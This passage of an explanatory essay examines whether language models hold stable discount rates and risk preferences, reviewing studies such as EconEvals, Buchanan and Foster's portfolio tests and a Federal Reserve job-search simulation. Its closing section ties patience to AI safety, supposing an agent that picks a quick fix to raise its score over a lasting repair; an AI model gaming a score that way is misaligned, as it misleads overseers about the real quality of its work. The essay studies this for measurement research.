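| Same question again | Same rate, apart from noise | Same rate, apart from noise | Same rate, apart from noise |
| Irrelevant rewording, no chooser named | Small change | Small change | Possibly a large change |
| Persona or instruction | Model's own rate still shows through | New rate replaces the default | New rate |
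| Different task, no chooser named | One task predicts the other | One task predicts the other | Little agreement |

Repeating the same prompt can't show whether a model has a stable preference or answers as whatever kind of chooser the prompt suggests, because the same prompt should suggest the same chooser each time. Only tests that change the prompt can separate these hypotheses, and their results depend on which changes the researcher makes.

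### Dividing up the variation

Suppose a researcher estimates a discount rate for several models under several prompts, using n answers for each combination. The variance of these estimates has four parts:

total variance = model + prompt + interaction + noise/n

The model part measures how much the models' averages differ. The prompt part measures shifts that all models share, such as every model being less patient with tokens than with dollars. The interaction measures shifts that differ between models and can therefore change their ranking. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the noise, so asking one question a thousand times may give a very precise estimate that holds only for that question.

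The following figures are invented. They are annual discount rates for three models, with enough answers that noise is negligible.

| Model | Choosing for Anna | Choosing for Ben | Survey paid in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 5% | 40% |
| B | 8% | 7% | 20% |
| C | 12% | 12% | 30% |

With only the Anna and Ben prompts, differences between models account for 98% of the variance, and a researcher would report a robust preference. Adding the token survey reduces that share to 5%, while the prompt accounts for 79% and the interaction between model and prompt for 16%. Both analyses are correct for the prompts they include. The ranking of the models also changes, with model A the most patient when choosing for Anna or Ben and the least patient in the survey.

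A large prompt effect would be less of a problem if it were the same for every model. If the token survey had raised every model's rate by 25 points, a researcher could still say which model was more patient, because the ranking would not have changed.

### Sixteen models choosing for a user

The February 2026 version of *EconEvals* tested 16 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each model chose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The one-year offers ran from $101 to $120 in steps of a dollar, and the one-month offers from $100.10 to $105 in steps of ten cents. Each model answered each of the 240 delayed offers 20 times, with the order of the options reversed in half of the trials. The prompt asked the model to give its reasons before choosing.

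A chooser with a fixed interest rate would refuse every offer below some amount and accept every offer above it. The researchers searched for the annual rate whose cutoffs best matched each model's choices. The reliability score is 1 minus the average gap between the model's choices and those a chooser with that rate would make. The table shows six of the models, including those with the lowest and highest overall rates.

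| Model | Overall rate | Reliability | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3% | 0.95 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
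| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% |

Reliability was at least 0.80 for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 0.75, and it tended to be higher in newer models. Scores near 0.80 are weak evidence of an orderly trade-off, because the lowest possible score is about 0.5. A model that chose at random would score 0.5 at any one delay, and a model that ignored the amounts and chose to wait 80% of the time would score 0.80. GPT-5's score of 0.98 is strong evidence, at least for this prompt, because a model that often guessed or favored one position would score lower.

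A second test checked whether the models could apply a given rate. The prompt added that the user wanted choices consistent with an annual interest rate, which ranged from 1% to 20%, and the offers were close to the point of indifference. For example, with a rate of 5% and a delay of one year, the right answer was to refuse $104 and $105 and accept $106 and $107. The 15 models tested were right 94% to 100% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro was not tested because Google had withdrawn it by then.

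This result makes it unlikely that the models' default rates come from poor arithmetic. It also shows how easily an instruction replaces the default. The models' default rates differed by a factor of three, but when the prompt stated a rate, they all made nearly the same choices. Across the 20 stated rates, almost all of the variance would therefore come from the prompt rather than the model. That would not show instability, because a good adviser should follow the client's rate.

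The default discount rates resemble the returns people might expect from savings or investments. A model's 5% rate could come from an assumption that the user can earn 5% elsewhere, rather than from a time preference. Differences between models might then reflect different assumed returns. Researchers could test this by asking each model, in a separate conversation, what return the user could expect, and comparing the answer with the model's discount rate.

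### Changing the delay

A stable exponential discounter would have the same discount rate at every delay. With one observation per model at each delay, differences between models account for about 63% of the variance in rates, and differences between delays account for about 11%. The remaining 25% combines noise and the interaction between model and delay. Excluding Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose rates vary most, barely changes these shares.

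Part of the remaining variation may still come from a stable rule. At 24.8% a year, Gemini 3 Pro Preview required about $2 extra to wait a month. If it required 9% a year plus a fixed $1.35 for the trouble of waiting, its measured rates at the four delays would be about 25%, 12%, 10% and 9%, close to the actual 24.8%, 12.4%, 12.0% and 9.0%. In one trial, the model refused $105 in a month and gave a reason that fits this account, writing that the extra $5 would not make up for the bother of waiting and keeping track of the payment. *EconEvals* suggests a cost of this kind and also mentions hyperbolic discounting, which Mazeika and colleagues had proposed.

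The experiment did not test one prediction of the fixed-cost account. If the immediate payment were $10,000, a fixed cost of $1.35 would hardly matter, and the discount rate at one month should fall to about 9%. A hyperbolic discounter would still have a higher rate at one month than at five years.

### Thirty-six names

To test whether the rates depended on the prompt, the researchers told six of the models the user's name. They used 36 names from a well-known study of hiring discrimination, split equally among those associated with white women, white men, African-American women and African-American men. Model identity explained 97.9% of the variance in the estimated rates, and the name explained 0.31%.

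*EconEvals* gives the delay in this test as one month in the description of the design and as one year in the results. One year must be right, because the researchers compare the named prompts with a rate of 12.0% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview when no name is given, which is the model's rate at one year. Its rate at one month was 24.8%.

The names had no detectable effect overall. They explained 0.31% of the variance, slightly less than the roughly 0.35% that 36 names would explain by chance. One model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, did show a small difference by gender. It averaged 13.0% for women's names and 12.3% for men's, so it required slightly more money on behalf of women for the same delay.

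The 97.9% figure also depends on which models the researchers included. At one year and without names, five of the six models had rates between 3.4% and 5.7%, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview's was 12.0%. That one model accounts for nearly 80% of the variance between the six. Without it, model identity would explain roughly 75% to 80% of the variation, even though the names' effect would be just as tiny. This assumes that the variation not explained by model identity is spread evenly across the models.

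The test shows that these models' advice doesn't depend on the user's name, which should be irrelevant. This counts against the idea that any change of wording changes a model's preferences. But a different name is a small change, because the model is still advising someone it knows almost nothing about, and the sum is still $100. All three hypotheses are consistent with a model ignoring a name in that setting.

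Larger changes of task have produced much larger differences. A Claude and a Gemini model had annual rates of about 58% on the Kirby questionnaire, although these may not be the versions tested in *EconEvals*. Qwen3-4B's rates ranged from below 18.5% to 657% across three tasks, but those tasks differed in several ways at once. An intermediate experiment would keep the $100 and the adviser's role but change the language, the currency and the order of the sentences. *EconEvals* uses its scores mainly to rank models and leaves open how far the interest rates apply in other contexts.

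### The same question in three wordings

Buchanan and Foster tested a slightly larger change by repeating their estimates with three wordings of the same question. Their paper, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measures only attitudes to risk, despite its title. The models choose between portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation. All are held for one year, so no option pays later than another.

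The original prompt described each portfolio in a sentence. A second version listed the same figures compactly, and a third used other neutral words, such as "select" for "choose". Seven open-weight models answered directly, and the estimates come from their logits, so the estimates contain no sampling noise.

Some models were far more stable than others. The published estimates imply what expected return each model would require to exchange a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% for one with a standard deviation of 30%. Llama 3.1 8B would require about 13.8% with the original wording, 10.1% with the neutral synonyms and 5.1% with the compact list. Depending on the version used, a researcher would call this model either strongly averse to risk or almost indifferent to it. Gemma 4 31B's lowest and highest estimates differed by only about 13%.

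Across all seven models and three wordings, the model accounts for 30% of the variance in estimated risk aversion, the wording for 20% and the interaction between them for 50%. The estimates for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B are less trustworthy because these models responded much less strongly than the others to differences in return, and the calculation divides by the strength of that response. Without these two, the model's share rises to 73% and the interaction's falls to 18%. Much of the apparent instability therefore comes from models that respond only weakly to the quantities in the question, a problem also common in research on time preferences.

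Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio that was worse than both others, which should not affect the choice between the original two. On average, the models' preference between those two still changed considerably, although the models almost always ranked portfolios consistently across separate pairs. GPT-4o's score corresponds to a shift that would turn an even split into about 85% to 15%. A similar test of patience would add "$90 in a month" to a choice between $100 now and $120 in a year. Nobody should want the $90, but adding it could change how often the model chooses to wait for the $120.

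Reasoning before answering lowered estimated risk aversion in two of four models and raised it in the other two, which left the four estimates somewhat closer together. It made choices respond more strongly to the returns, but it also made the position bias larger in all four models.

The most useful result for the three hypotheses comes from fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, adjusting its weights so that its choices would match a chosen level of risk aversion. On portfolios that had not appeared in training, the version with a target of 0.0001 had an estimated value of 0.000087, and the version with a target of 0.0045 had an estimated value of 0.00456. Both versions also treated identical options almost equally, more so than the original model did.

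So a model's weights can hold a precise preference that the prompt does not state, but this doesn't show that ordinary training produces such preferences. The trained versions also answered the same kind of question they had been trained on. A harder test would train a model to discount money at 10% a year using one wording, then ask it about wages, deliveries or investments in another language. If the 10% carried over, researchers could use the model to check other ways of measuring time preferences. A method that failed to recover the known rate in this model couldn't tell us much about an unknown rate in another.

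### Patience in a job search

Time preferences should also show up in decisions that aren't presented as a choice between now and later. In a Federal Reserve working paper, *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) inferred discount factors from a simulated job search. The model plays an unemployed worker who gets one job offer a day. It can accept the offer and earn that wage permanently, or refuse it, collect a daily benefit and see another offer the next day.

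A patient worker holds out for a higher wage. With β as the discount factor for one day, the lowest wage worth accepting satisfies

lowest wage = benefit + β/(1 − β) × expected gain from the next offer

where the expected gain is how far the next offer exceeds that wage on average, counting lower offers as zero. Take an invented case with a benefit of $40 a day and offers that are equally likely to be $60 or $100. For a worker who would just accept $60, the expected gain is half of $40, or $20. The formula becomes 60 = 40 + 20 × β/(1 − β), so β is 0.5. A worker who refuses the $60 has a higher β.

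The scenario also includes a chance of dying each day, which multiplies β by the probability of survival. Suppose that chance is 5% in the invented case. A worker with an annual discount rate of 10% would hold out for about $94.30 a day, and one with Kirby's human benchmark, equivalent to 475% a year, for about $93.80. Because people with very different levels of patience would behave almost identically, a β far below 1 in this kind of task probably reflects difficulty solving the search problem more than ordinary impatience.

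The prompt makes this interpretation more likely because it tells the worker to maximize lifetime income. Someone following that instruction should value a dollar next year the same as a dollar today, apart from the chance of dying. So the baseline task has a correct answer, and a lower β would mean the model miscalculated or did not follow the instruction.

Cook and colleagues tested open-weight models, most with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. They first checked whether the models' choices made sense. No worker should accept a permanent wage below the benefit, but nearly all the models sometimes did. Larger models tended to do better, while the reasoning versions of Microsoft's Phi 4 did worse than the ordinary version. OLMo 2 rarely made this mistake, partly because it rejected too many offers in general.

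The researchers also described the task as selling a good on a market and as holding a financial instrument that pays a dividend, because many models had recognized the original as the McCall search model, a standard problem in economics. A model that recognizes the problem may reproduce the textbook solution it has learned, which would reveal little about its patience.

They conclude that the models' choices in this task were less consistently compatible with any discount factor than their choices in simple sharing games, and that the preferences were more fragile. They also describe stable discounting under tightly controlled prompts. The two statements are compatible if β is stable within one description of the task but changes between descriptions. They would accept β as a deep feature of the model even if it changed with the description, provided it did not change with the wages and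 benefits. This standard is weaker than invariance, and a chooser that exists only in one context could meet it.

### When personas fail but a new story works

The sharing games in the same paper show how the choice of prompts affects a conclusion about stability. In one, the model decides how much of a pot of money to offer another player, though it would keep the most by offering nothing. Cook and colleagues gave seven models many personas that varied in details such as education, age, location and attitude to risk. The persona explained about two-thirds of the variance in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% for each of the other six models.

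When the researchers described the same payoffs as a currency trade, in which a trader decides how large a discount to offer a buyer, offers generally moved towards zero. In both Llama 4 models, they fell all the way to zero. An experiment that varied only the personas would not have shown this, and those six models would have seemed to have a robust preference for fairness.

The change of story is partly relevant to the choice, because a player who shares a pot has a reason to be fair that a trader dealing with an institution does not, and people also share less as social distance grows. The result is therefore better evidence that the model has a replaceable default than that it has no preference at all. It is also a reason not to assume that a persona test is the hardest test of stability, since changing who chooses may matter less than changing the kind of situation.

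### The simulation view

Some researchers think language models normally work by simulation. In 2023, the economist John Horton proposed using models as simulated economic agents. An experimenter gives them information, resources and preferences, then observes what they do. On this view, it makes little sense to ask for a model's own discount rate, because the experimenter supplies the chooser and the model simulates how that chooser would behave.

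Murray Shanahan and colleagues, also in 2023, described chatbots as playing characters and illustrated the idea with the game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions thinks of an object at the start, but a model need not have settled on one. Its replies narrow the possibilities, and if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier replies.

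A model's patience could also vary between conversations but stay stable within each one. Suppose a model answers with perfect consistency within each conversation, but like someone with a discount rate of 10% in half of them and 100% in the other half. Goli and Singh asked every question in a new conversation, so this pattern would appear in their data as noise around an intermediate rate. To detect it, researchers could ask twenty questions in each of many conversations and compare the variation within conversations with the variation between them. They would have to vary the opening question, because a model may also give consistent answers just by repeating its first choice.

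*EconEvals* gives one reply to the strongest form of this view. Each of GPT-5's answers came from a separate query, and together they matched a single cutoff almost perfectly. If the model draws a new chooser for every conversation, it must draw nearly the same one each time under this prompt. The study also differs from simulation research by treating models as economic agents in their own right. A company that lets a model make purchases is affected by the model's default choices, whether or not the model is playing a character. GPT-5's answers show that a default can be consistent under one prompt, but not that it carries over to others.

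Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, report evidence that seems to favour simulation. They showed pairs of life stories, which differed in features such as income, lifespan and working conditions, to GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life in each pair they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

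A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without knowing anything about the individual. If 70% of people prefer one of two lives, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time, because 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that always gave the majority's answer would agree with a random person 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 may therefore be reporting what most people would choose, even though it was asked what it would prefer. It could also have preferences of its own that happen to resemble the majority's. A useful test would include questions on which most people choose one option but the model's training as an assistant favours the other.

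### How stable people are

People's discount rates also change with the wording of the question, as the hidden-zero effect shows. If any wording effect ruled out a stable preference, people would not have one either.

People do, however, tend to keep their place relative to others. Kris Kirby reported in 2009 that when the same students took his questionnaire a year apart, their discount rates correlated at about 0.7, which means the first score accounts for about half of the variance in the second. Everyone could still have become more or less patient in the meantime, because a correlation measures how well people keep their relative positions.

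A person who is retested after a year has a different mood, bank balance and set of recent experiences. For a model, the closest equivalent is a change in the prompt. Asking a model the same questions a year later would measure only sampling noise, unless the company had changed the weights.

The published rates in *EconEvals* allow a rough version of this test. Across the 16 models, the rates at one year and five years correlate at 0.72, and the rates at one month and five years at 0.54, so models that were relatively patient at one delay tended to be relatively patient at another. But the prompts differed only in the delay, many of the models are related, and 16 is a small sample. Correlations between different tasks, such as choosing for a user, answering the Kirby questionnaire and searching for a job, would be stronger evidence. A correlation near 0.7 would suggest that models are about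 as consistent as people. One near zero would favour the context-only hypothesis, provided each task was reliable enough for a correlation to appear.

Companies also replace their models much faster than people's preferences change. The overall rate was 5.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which Google released later the same year. For Anthropic's Sonnet models, the rate fell from 11.4% in version 3.5 to 6.8% in version 4.5. Even if each version has a stable preference, measuring one version doesn't reliably predict the preference of the next.

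### From a discount rate to a long-term goal

Safety researchers would like to know whether a model pursues goals that extend beyond its current task. A discount rate is only indirectly relevant, because it measures how quickly something loses value with delay, not whether the model values anything in the first place. A model that doesn't discount at all might have no goal beyond finishing the current conversation, while one that discounts steeply could still plan for the distant future if the payoff were large enough. With the hyperbolic k of 0.0016 that several models scored on the Kirby questionnaire, a reward ten years away keeps about 15% of its value.

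If models have stable preferences, questionnaire answers are still useful evidence. Researchers could average over many wordings, estimate the remaining error and use the result to predict how a model weighs time in other decisions. They would need to show that the prediction works, since how patient a model is with a user's $100 might have little to do with how patient it is in its own work.

If models have default time preferences, their answers describe how they choose without special instructions. A company that deploys a model as a trading agent and tells it to maximize this quarter's profit may have replaced those preferences. Researchers would then have to test the model with the agent's actual instructions, and retest it whenever those instructions changed. A patient default would give little assurance that the agent is patient, because a single sentence in *EconEvals* was enough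 to set the interest rate anywhere from 1% to 20%.

If no preference exists apart from the context, a questionnaire measures only how the model answers questionnaires, and the discount rate it yields would not be evidence of how the model behaves as an agent. Researchers would have to observe the agent at work, for instance as it chooses between a quick fix that raises its score today and a slower repair that prevents failures next month. They could then vary the length of the project and the size of the later benefit, as they now vary the delay and the dollar amount in questionnaires.
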